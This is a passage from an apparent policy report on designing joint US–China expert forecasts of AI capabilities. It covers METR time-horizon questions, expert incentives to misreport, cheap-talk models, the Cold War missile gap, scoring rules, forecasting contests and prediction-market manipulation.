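The threshold and date have to leave room for disagreement. The pace of improvement that METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), means the threshold has to be well above what current models reach. Suppose the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours at that point. Reaching 160 hours would take about 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model would get there in late August 2027, while at the seven-month pace of 2019 to 2025 it would take until May 2028. An 80-hour threshold would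 be much less useful, because models would pass it before the end of 2027 at either pace.

The three-month wait for data is needed because METR takes at least a week or two to measure a model and does not promise to measure every one. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. The line about corrections is needed because METR's estimates can change. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, and the fix cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. That could have changed the answer to a question close to its threshold.

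### Three ways the draft could fail

The first danger is that models become too capable for the tasks to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but measuring a 160-hour horizon well would require tasks longer than 160 hours, and METR would have to pay a skilled person for a month or more to time each one.

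Voiding the question when this happens would distort the forecast, since tasks are most likely to run out when AI improves quickly. Suppose an expert gives a 50 percent chance that some public model reaches 160 hours in time. If one does, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that METR can't measure it and the question is void. If none does, she puts the chance of a void at 10 percent. The chance that the question settles as yes is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the chance that it settles as no is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Her honest forecast of a yes, given that the question is settled, is 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31 percent. A reader who took that as her view of AI progress would think her far more sceptical than she is.

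The organisers could reduce the problem by asking about 40, 80 and 160 hours together. If METR says a model is beyond its reliable range, that would count as a yes for every threshold inside the range. For the highest threshold, experts would also state the chance that the question ends up void. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* partly covers the same risk by accepting a "clear successor" to METR's tasks if it is of comparable difficulty. Rival states would want a firmer test than "clear", so the draft asks for five models scored on both sets of tasks.

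The second danger is secret models. METR publishes estimates only for models that the public can use, but governments will also worry about models that a laboratory has built and not released. If companies began holding back their best models for security reasons, the public horizon could stall while actual capability kept rising, and the question would resolve as no for the wrong reason. The only honest fix is to keep the word "public" in the question and in any headline about it. A second question could ask how many months pass between a model's first use inside a company and its release, using dates that companies disclose later, though it would not cover state laboratories that disclose no dates.

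The third danger is that Chinese experts would have to trust METR, which is American and keeps its tasks private, partly so that developers can't train on them. They would have some reason to, since METR has measured Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, several from Qwen and Kimi K2 Thinking. But it has limited staff, and if it skipped a strong Chinese model, the question could resolve wrongly without anyone cheating. Chinese officials might also worry that the US government could one day press METR to delay a result, and American officials would have the same worry about a measuring body in Shanghai.

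A second body, in China, could measure the same thing, but its figures wouldn't match the first's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to another set of tasks and gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. The figures also depend on which people do the tasks. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between individuals, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So two careful bodies could report 70 and 160 hours for the same model. They would first need to test the same dozen open models, so that the judges knew how to convert one scale to the other.

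The growth rate is less sensitive to these differences. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. A panel could therefore ask about the doubling time as well as the level, and judges could compare an American and a Chinese series even if their estimates in hours differed. The doubling time still needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth came from easier gains. Above half an hour, his conversion from human time to difficulty is close to linear on METR's logarithmic scale, so this problem should affect recent trends less.

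### Splitting a strategic question into indicators

No single measure is enough to answer the questions governments care about most, such as whether the other side is close to automating AI research. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a method for such questions. Analysts list the factors that would affect the answer, look for a published measure of each, and ask a crowd to forecast it. They then compare the crowd's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the past trend. A large difference suggests that the crowd expects something to change.

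For automated research, a US–China panel could forecast the time horizon, the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models on the same tasks, and some measure of models' judgment. METR has tested judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Any rise from zero would be easy to notice, but the scores depend on the opinion of METR's staff, so a Chinese panel might want its own researchers to score the same designs without knowing which model wrote them.

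Experts can agree on every indicator and still disagree about the strategic question, because they differ over what the indicators imply. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A US–China panel might likewise agree closely about 2027 and remain decades apart on when AGI will arrive. Settling that larger argument would require questions on which the two views predict different things. Negotiators who only need a trigger for an agreement could still use the forecasts by defining the trigger in terms of the indicators.

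## Why an expert might not report what they believe

A well-written question tells both sides exactly what they are forecasting, but it can't make anyone answer honestly. A sceptic could accept every rule about thresholds, data sources and judges and still argue that a joint forecast is worthless:

1. Experts have outside stakes, meaning that they gain or lose from what the forecast says, whether or not it is accurate.
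2. The events are years away, so nobody will expose a false report in time to punish it.
3. Neither side can check the evidence behind the other side's numbers.
4. Therefore the experts will say whatever suits them, and readers learn nothing from the forecast.

Scoring rules might make up for the lack of punishment, and shared data might help with checking. The claim about stakes is more basic, because an expert with nothing to gain from a false forecast has little reason to give one.

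### Lying and other ways to mislead

An expert misreports strategically when she states a probability other than the one she believes in order to influence what others do. For example, an American expert might privately give a 30 percent chance that AI will run a laboratory's research by the end of 2030, but say 50 percent because she wants Congress to spend more on security.

Her colleague might give his honest number but withhold test results that would have lowered everyone else's. Economists treat withholding and lying separately. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, some models assume that people can withhold information but not lie, while "cheap talk" models let them say anything. Withholding is easier to deal with if readers know that the results exist, because they can ask why he won't show them. A rival government usually doesn't know they exist.

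Other experts mislead without meaning to. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, which a rule against lying would not prevent. Experts can also assume that a rival thinks as they do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts in the 1950s expected the Soviet Union to follow the American lead by building a large fleet of intercontinental bombers. In 1955 they forecast nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. In 1960, American intelligence put the Soviet force at about 135, including tankers, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

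A Soviet air display in 1955 had encouraged the mistake. The same ten bombers seem to have flown past the reviewing stand in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought they had seen at least twenty, which under their usual rules meant up to forty in all. The analysts reported what they believed, but the Soviet Union had misled them.

A government can also get the forecast it wants from honest experts by choosing which ones to send. Suppose a ministry can pick from a hundred researchers whose median dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2060. If it wants to look unhurried, it can send ten of those who say 2050 or later. The delegation's middle date will be about 2055, ten years later than the whole group's. Rewarding accuracy wouldn't fix this, but organisers could survey the larger group anonymously and publish its answers next to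 the delegation's.

### What an expert might gain

The most obvious reason is money. Governments spend more on AI research, defence and safety when they think powerful systems are close or a rival is ahead, so experts who would receive the money may give earlier dates than they believe. Experts whose budgets would be cut to pay for it have a reason to give later dates.

Export controls give prominent people in both countries a stake in how China's progress is perceived. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. He soon softened the remark, saying that China was nanoseconds behind. Nvidia loses sales to American controls on chips, and its case against them is stronger if China is catching up anyway. In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* that Americans exaggerated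 his company's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. Huawei is a target of the controls, and would probably attract fewer new ones if it looked weak. The stake can therefore favour either praising China's progress or playing it down, though both men may have meant what they said.

An employee of an AI company might forecast late dates to discourage regulation, or early ones to attract investors. A campaigner for strict regulation has a reason to forecast early dates.

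An expert may also care how the rival reacts to a forecast. A government that fears a race would like its rival to stay calm, which favours forecasting later dates, while one that wants to deter its rival may prefer to seem more advanced than it is. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted after the launch of the first satellite in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. *Cover for Thor* describes a similar idea in a democracy, a British outline plan from the same period to persuade the Soviets that they could not easily knock out vulnerable missiles in Europe.

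Experts may be afraid to contradict a ministry or an employer at home, which pushes them towards the official view.

Many experts do have a stake in how governments respond to their forecasts, but readers often can't tell whether it pushes those forecasts earlier or later. Readers could correct for a bias that every American shared, such as exaggerating by ten points, but they can't when some want Congress to hurry and others want Beijing to relax. A joint forecast also reaches both governments, so an American who says 2028 to win a budget in Washington is also telling Beijing. If she worries about an arms race, that should make her more careful.

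An expert's incentive to distort a forecast also depends on the question. A forecast of whether AI will run a laboratory's research by 2030 could affect budgets and treaties. A forecast of METR's time horizon next December probably won't, so experts have less reason to distort it. Academics without company shares or government contracts have less to gain by doing so on either question, though they may still have a reputation for optimism or alarm to defend.

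### Talks as a way to gather intelligence

Governments may also value talks for what they can learn about the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this case in July 2026. She said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

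A Chinese expert has a good reason to hold back, because a probability alone can reveal a secret. Suppose organisers ask ten Chinese experts how likely a Chinese model is to pass some test by June. Nine say 20 percent, and the tenth, who has seen an unreleased model pass it, says 95 percent. American readers of the individual answers would guess that such a model exists, though nobody had mentioned it.

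An expert whose forecast would reveal a secret could protect it by giving the same answer as most of the panel, say 20 percent, which would be misreporting, or by declining to answer. Her ministry could also keep her off the panel, which would then lose its best-informed member. Publishing only the group's median would hide her answer, but the median would still be 20 percent, as if she had not taken part. An American engineer who has seen an unreleased system at work would face the same choice. Organisers could reduce the problem by asking only about publicly available models, but governments worry at least as much about unreleased ones.

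### What a biased expert can still convey

An expert who has a stake and can lie without risk may still reveal some of what they know, so the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In this model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both, and the sender in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

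A simple model shows why an expert might misreport their probability that AI will run a laboratory's research by 2030. The government doesn't know this probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It chooses a level of preparation, also from 0 to 1, and wants that level to match the expert's probability. The expert wants it to be 0.1 higher than the probability. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level they wanted.

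If the government believed exact numbers, an expert whose true estimate was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the government expected this and subtracted 0.1, the expert would report 0.7 so that the government still arrived at 0.6. Each correction would lead to more exaggeration, so no exact report would be credible.

But the expert can credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose "low" means that the truth is below some cutoff t. After "low", the government's best choice is the middle of the lower range, t/2. After "high" it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. An expert exactly at the cutoff must not mind which message she sends, or experts just to one side of it would switch. She wants t + 0.1, so that must lie halfway between the two choices:

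t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

The solution is t = 0.3, so the government prepares at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high". An expert who believes the true value is 0.2 wants the government to prepare at 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, she honestly says "low".

If the bias is b instead of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 − 2b. However many ranges there are, each must be 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 0.1, three ranges can't fit, because their widths would be w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. When b is 0.25, the lower of two ranges has zero width.

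| How much higher the expert wants the answer | The most she can credibly convey | Government's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 |
| 0.05 | One of three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

An expert who wants the answer to be 0.1 higher can send only two messages, but these remove 63 percent of the error the government would make if it heard nothing. So when an expert has a known stake, a reader of a joint forecast shouldn't make much of the difference between 62 and 68 percent, though the difference between 15 and 65 percent may well be informative.

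These are best cases, because whenever a certain number of ranges can work, any smaller number can too, including a single range that conveys nothing (Columbia University lecture slides on the model). If a government ignores everything its rival's experts say, they have no reason to choose their words carefully, which makes it reasonable to ignore them. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, and the theorem still holds.

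Some scholars of international relations draw the harsher conclusion that observers should ignore cheap talk and watch actions that require a sacrifice instead. Yarhi-Milo explains their reasoning that actors with good or bad intentions could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice. This is right when the speaker wants the same thing whatever the truth is. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they would be as employees, and they all answer "good". The expert in the table is different because both she and the government want more preparation when the risk is higher. American and Chinese experts who want to avoid an AI accident share an interest of this kind, even if they disagree about who should lead.

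The model assumes that the reader knows the size and direction of the expert's bias, which is mostly untrue of a US–China panel. Beijing may not know whether a particular American expert wants to alarm or reassure it, and one expert may want each government to draw a different conclusion. The model also covers only a single conversation. An expert who expects to meet the same people for years, and to lose their trust if they catch her exaggerating, may be more honest than it predicts.

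### Two experts who want opposite things

If a biased expert reveals only part of what she knows, a decision-maker could ask a second one. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two experts who speak in turn. They found that consulting both never helps when they lean the same way and always helps when they lean in opposite directions, except that a panel made up only of extremists has no value. If experts who lean in opposite directions can rebut each other in a longer debate, the whole truth may come out. Roughly, a claim is easier to believe when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when someone who would gain from disputing it doesn't.

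American and Chinese experts on a panel don't always have opposing interests. The heads of two AI laboratories, one in Beijing and one in San Francisco, may both want their governments to spend more, and both may lean towards early dates in their forecasts. In the model, hearing from the second would then add nothing. Two Americans may be more useful together if one wants more spending and the other fears regulation. Organisers who want opposed experts would have to choose them by their stakes in each question.

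The result also requires that both experts know the truth and don't coordinate. Nobody knows the truth about AI timelines, and if both experts sincerely make the same mistake, neither will correct it. If experts from one side agree on their answers beforehand, forming what this report calls a bloc, the reader gets only one opinion, however many experts sign it.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The "missile gap" is an unusually well-documented case of experts forecasting a rival's technology when they had a stake in the forecast. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.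 In an internal review released as the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the analyst Howard Stoertz called this the greatest overestimate of the period.

The agencies made these forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA drafted the estimates from all the agencies' contributions, and any agency could record a dissent. The estimates were a little like joint forecasts, but they gave ranges for the number of launchers instead of probabilities, and all the authors were American.

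The table shows what they expected the Soviets to have in mid-1961. The February 1960 figures and the true number come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June 1961 figures from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

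| Date of estimate | CIA or agreed text | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the agreed range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961, on current strength | 10–25 | About 50 | No dissent |
| Actual launchers, mid-1961 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. In August 1960 the first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. Over the following year, photographs showed that many suspected launch sites were something else or that building had barely begun. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviets had built very few of their bulky first missile while they worked on a better one.

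The new evidence also improved the forecasts. The Office of the Historian volume shows that in August 1960 the CIA expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. In September 1961 the agreed forecast for the same date was 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91.

The order of the estimates matches the services' interests. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for American bombers and missiles, many of which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Bird and Bird write that the services' positions reflected their conviction that the projections would affect their share of the defence budget. Army and Navy analysts were nearest the truth, but their low figures suited their services too, so being right doesn't show that they were disinterested.

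The Air Force also held back evidence. It kept a long list of suspected launch sites largely to itself. In early 1960 it briefed the other agencies on its conclusions but did not give the technical committee the data behind them. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, formally requested the data. After the Air Force handed over the list, a working group assessed about 95 places. It confirmed only one, the Soviet test range, and rated none of the others as probable.

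Yet it is hard to show that Air Force analysts said anything they didn't believe. Greg Thielmann, a former US Foreign Service officer, writes in the Arms Control Association article that the service benefited from inflated estimates but that its motives are difficult to establish. In their dissent of June 1961, the analysts argued that Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority, and that American intelligence could expect to find at most a small part of a programme the Soviets were hiding so carefully. The Army and Navy looked at the same empty photographs and argued that searchers would have noticed a large programme of such big, rail-dependent missiles. An officer who had spent a career preparing for a Soviet attack might sincerely find the Air Force's argument more convincing. If the Air Force promoted officers who thought that way, it could have produced inflated estimates without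 asking anyone to lie.

Ignorance helps explain why everyone's estimates were too high. The August 1960 estimate admitted that the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs. The CIA, which had no missiles of its own to pay for, was also wrong by a factor of nearly forty. Stoertz wrote that intelligence officers would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. In the following decade, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts underestimated Soviet launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them before. If a wish for bigger budgets had been the main cause, the estimates should have stayed too high. But missing evidence can't explain everything. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, apparently because they started from different assumptions.

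Some of the confusion came from how people read the numbers. Thielmann writes that until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, which listeners compared with what the United States planned to build. An honest worst-case estimate can mislead people who take it for a prediction. In June 1961, State Department intelligence gave separate estimates for the likely Soviet force, 75 to 125 launchers, and the largest possible one, 200.

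The evidence suggests that ignorance caused most of the shared error, while the services' interests probably widened the gaps between their estimates. In August 1960 even the Army and Navy estimates were 46 launchers too high. The Air Force estimate was another 150 higher, so at most roughly 150 launchers of its error could have come from wanting a higher number than the Army and Navy did. If every service had reported honestly, that gap might have been smaller, but without the photographs probably none of them would have come close to the true number, four.

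## Rewards for accuracy when the expert has another stake

An organiser can't see what an expert believes, but can pay her according to how accurate her forecast turns out to be. Some payment formulas make an honest forecast her best choice if she cares only about the payment. It is harder to get an honest forecast from an expert who also wants it to help secure a budget or a treaty, or to keep a rival state calm.

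### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

The simplest such formula is the Brier score turned into money. The organisers pay the expert

a − k(r − x)²

where r is the probability she reports, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a is a fixed fee, and k sets how much a miss costs her. If she believes the probability is p, she expects to lose k(1 − r)² with probability p and kr² with probability 1 − p. On average she loses

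k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The term p(1 − p) depends only on her belief, so her report can't change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected pay is highest when she reports what she believes, which makes the rule proper. If her belief is 0.30 and k is $1,000, she expects to lose $210 of her fee by reporting 0.30 and $250 by reporting 0.50. The expected cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, so small lies are very cheap. Adding five points to her report costs her an expected $2.50.

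The proof assumes that the expert cares only about her average pay. If she also dislikes risk, she may move her report towards 0.50, which pays the same whether or not the event happens. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) examines which rules still give a risk-averse expert reason to report truthfully. An older remedy is to let the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, since everyone prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

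Checking an expert's calibration would not replace the quadratic rule. If she believes 10 percent on half the questions and 50 percent on the other half, she can answer 30 percent to all of them and still look well calibrated, but the quadratic rule would charge her an extra $40 per question on average. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses how an expert with a stake can exploit the freedom that a calibration check leaves her.

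### The shading formula

Now give the expert an outside stake worth b for each unit of her report. If b is $400, she gains $4 for every percentage point she adds. Leaving out what she can't change, she wants to maximise

br − k(r − p)²

The slope of this expression is b − 2k(r − p), which is zero at

r = p + b/(2k)

With p at 0.30, k at $1,000 and b at $400, her best report is 0.50. She gives up $40 in expected score to gain $80 from the stake. If 10 of 20 experts do the same, the panel's average rises by 0.10.

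Delay makes this worse. If the stake pays off now but the accuracy reward comes years later, and she values the late payment at half its face value, then k is in effect $500. Her shading doubles to 0.40, she reports 0.70, and the panel's average rises by 0.20.

| k | Shading if she values the payment in full | Shading if she values it at half |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 points | 40 points |
| $5,000 | 4 points | 8 points |
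| $20,000 | 1 point | 2 points |

Organisers could pay more, but this gets expensive. If k is $20,000, an expert can lose up to $20,000 on one question, so she needs a fee of $20,000 per question to ensure she never owes the organisers money. With 20 experts and ten questions, they would have to set aside $4 million.

Coordination raises the price much further. Suppose each of ten experts gains $8,000 if the panel's average goes from 0 to 1. Each expert's report counts for a twentieth of the average, so her own b is $400. If the ten act as a bloc and each also counts the gain to the other nine, b becomes $4,000. With k at $1,000, the formula then gives a shift of 2.0, so all ten would report 100 percent.

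### Correcting for a stake

If readers know an expert's stake, they can undo the shading. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, extended the formula to any smooth proper rule. Under the quadratic rule, a stake that grows linearly with the report shifts every report from the expert's belief by the same amount. A reader who knows b and k can therefore subtract 0.20 to recover the belief, provided the report isn't 0 or 100 percent.

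Organisers can also build the correction into the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The mayor can deduct from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In the AI example, the organisers would charge the expert $4 for each percentage point she reports, which cancels her stake.

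This works only if they know the stake. If they guess $300 when it is $400, a shift of 5 points remains, which is tolerable. If they assume she wants a high number when she wants a low one, the charge adds to her stake, and she shades down by 40 points instead of 20. The direction of an expert's bias is often unclear on a US–China panel, so the charge could easily make the forecasts worse. Boutilier's more practical advice is to choose experts whose interests are small or already in line with the decision-maker's.

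An expert's stake may depend only on a decision. She might value a government programme at $90 and care only whether her forecast is high enough to start it. With k at $1,000, she will exaggerate by up to 30 points to get the programme, since 1,000 × 0.30² = 90. A government that wants to act only when the true chance is at least 40 percent can therefore announce that it will act on reports of 70 percent or more. Experts who believe the chance is at least 40 percent will report at least 70, and the others won't, because exaggerating that far would lose them more than $90. Lovén and Tarkoma worked out this arrangement mainly for AI systems that ask permission to act, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The government makes the right decision, but other readers can't distinguish beliefs between 40 and 70 percent, because everyone in that range reports 70. This is a serious drawback for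 a joint forecast, which at least two governments read.

Readers who don't know the experts' stakes have to wait for outcomes to detect shading, because if every expert shades upward by the same amount, their answers look just like those of honest experts whose estimates are higher. Detecting a shift of size d takes roughly 1/d² settled questions. A shift of 20 percentage points takes about 25 questions, and a shift of 5 points takes about 400, far more than any panel on AI is likely to have soon.

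### Questions that can settle early

Delay can distort a forecast even when the expert has no stake at all. Consider a question on whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030, where the organisers pay as soon as they know the answer. A yes could come in 2027, but a no can't come before the end of 2030. An expert who values money in 2030 at half as much as money in 2027 will care twice as much about scoring well if the answer is yes. If she believes 30 percent, and thinks the milestone will come in 2027 if it comes at all, her best report is

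(2 × 0.30) / (2 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 0.46

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, proved that impatient forecasters who get their reward when the event happens do best by predicting it too early. They looked for this effect on Metaculus by comparing 775 questions that settled on a fixed date with 798 that could settle early, but only as yes. They used forecasts from 202 people who had forecast many questions of both kinds, weighted to balance the topics. For events with a true chance of 30 percent, their fitted model gives an average forecast of 33 percent on the fixed-date questions and 36 percent on those that could settle early. For events with a true chance of 70 percent, forecasts on the questions that could settle early averaged 79 percent.

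The gap is convincing, but the explanation is less certain, because people who overestimate how fast the world changes would produce much the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann reply that when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts. But people who expect too much change would also underestimate the chance that nothing changes. Few of the forecasts were about AI, and half covered less than four months. If impatience is the cause, forecasts of AGI should be more distorted, and some published timelines would be too short for reasons unrelated to the technology.

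Of the four remedies they consider, they prefer questions with a fixed date and payment only on that date. For the draft question on METR's time horizon, that means holding back all payment until the judges meet in 2028, even if some model passes 160 hours a year earlier. The delay has a drawback that matters for rival states, because an expert who has to wait discounts the whole payment, and under the shading formula her outside stake then distorts her forecast more. Short questions avoid most of this problem, so a panel could ask each January about the following December, but the answers wouldn't directly forecast 2035. Organisers also can't delay the praise that someone who predicted a breakthrough receives on the day it happens.

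### Contests with one prize

Organisers often give one large prize to the best forecaster because it attracts attention and is simpler than paying everyone. This distorts reports even if nobody has a political motive. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance and another who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both are honest, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she says 95 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of the prize from 20 to 80 percent.

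Andrew Landgraf said he did this when he won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. In a contest on AI timelines, the same strategy would lead people away from the crowded middle and towards dates that few others had chosen.

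Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed formula, without any element of chance, can make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery instead. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 − (r − x)². Each forecaster can influence only her own score, and that score is proper, so honesty gives her the best chance. In the example, the forecaster who honestly says 80 wins with a chance of 48.5 percent if the event happens and 58.5 percent if it doesn't, or 50.5 percent overall by her own reckoning. If she says 95, that falls to 49.4 percent.

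The difference is only about one point, and it shrinks as the contest grows. None of 20 experts can have more than a 10 percent chance of winning, so the best forecaster usually won't win. Another version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster nearly always wins, but this version gives forecasters reason to report truthfully only if they treat the questions as unrelated. Questions about AI are closely related, since a year of fast progress would raise the answers to most of them.

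The lottery doesn't cancel an outside stake either. A $20,000 lottery among 20 experts gives each of them the same incentive as a k of $1,000, so the expert who gains $4 a point still adds 20 points to the forecast.

### Prediction markets and people who want to move the price

Nobody has to trust any one participant in a prediction market, because a trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. A trader with an outside stake might still lose money on purpose to push the price of "AGI by 2030" up or down. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that such traders can make the price more accurate. Other traders can profit by betting against a manipulator who pushes the price away from the evidence, which gives them a reason to study the question more carefully. In Hanson and Oprea's model, if the other traders aren't sure which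 price the manipulator wants, the average direction of the manipulation doesn't affect the price, and more uncertainty about the manipulator's target can improve accuracy.

As Hanson summarizes it in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the argument requires a real-money market in which almost anyone can trade. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies what happens when one participant has something to gain from the price. If everybody knows about the stake, the market can often still bring out all the information, because that participant can make a costly trade to win the others' trust. If the others don't know whether the stake exists, and it is large enough, the market no longer brings out all the information. Markets on AI are closer to the second case, since a large trader could be an investor, a laboratory employee, a ministry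 or someone with no outside stake.

Experiments also suggest that manipulation lasts longer than the theory implies. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, moving prices five points up or down and leaving some markets alone as a comparison. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but some of it remained after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another site were harder to move. A follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results. A five-point change may last because it looks plausible, and a jump from 30 to 80 percent might have drawn a much stronger response. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, also report laboratory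 evidence that these markets are vulnerable to manipulation.

Traders have less incentive to correct a manipulated price when the question takes longer to settle. Suppose a manipulator pushes a price from 30 to 50 cents. A trader who is sure that 30 is right can buy the opposite contract for 50 cents and expect it to be worth 70, a return of 40 percent. That return will attract many traders if the question settles in a year, but over ten years it comes to about 3.4 percent a year, which is hardly worth the risk.

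A government trying to manipulate a market can also outspend the traders who would correct the price. In a simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), large traders could shift prices in proportion to their share of the capital in the market. Even a small agency budget would be a large share of most markets on AI capabilities. The condition that almost anyone can trade would probably fail too, because mainland China bans most gambling and the people who know most, inside laboratories and intelligence agencies, usually can't bet on AI capabilities.

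A market would also be politically difficult. The United States cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003 amid fears that terrorists would trade to mislead those watching the prices, although its rules would not have allowed bets on where or when an attack would happen. A market between Washington and Beijing would face similar suspicion. Its price, like an average, would also hide any disagreement between Chinese and American traders. A panel can use market prices as an outside check, but I would not expect either government to accept them in place of its own experts' answers.

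### Rewards that need no outcome

Some questions will not be settled in time to reward anyone. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives two examples that apply directly to AI. One is outcomes so distant that the experts may not live to see them, and the other is global catastrophes, where the promise of a bonus afterwards would motivate nobody. For such questions, researchers have tried scoring experts against each other's answers.

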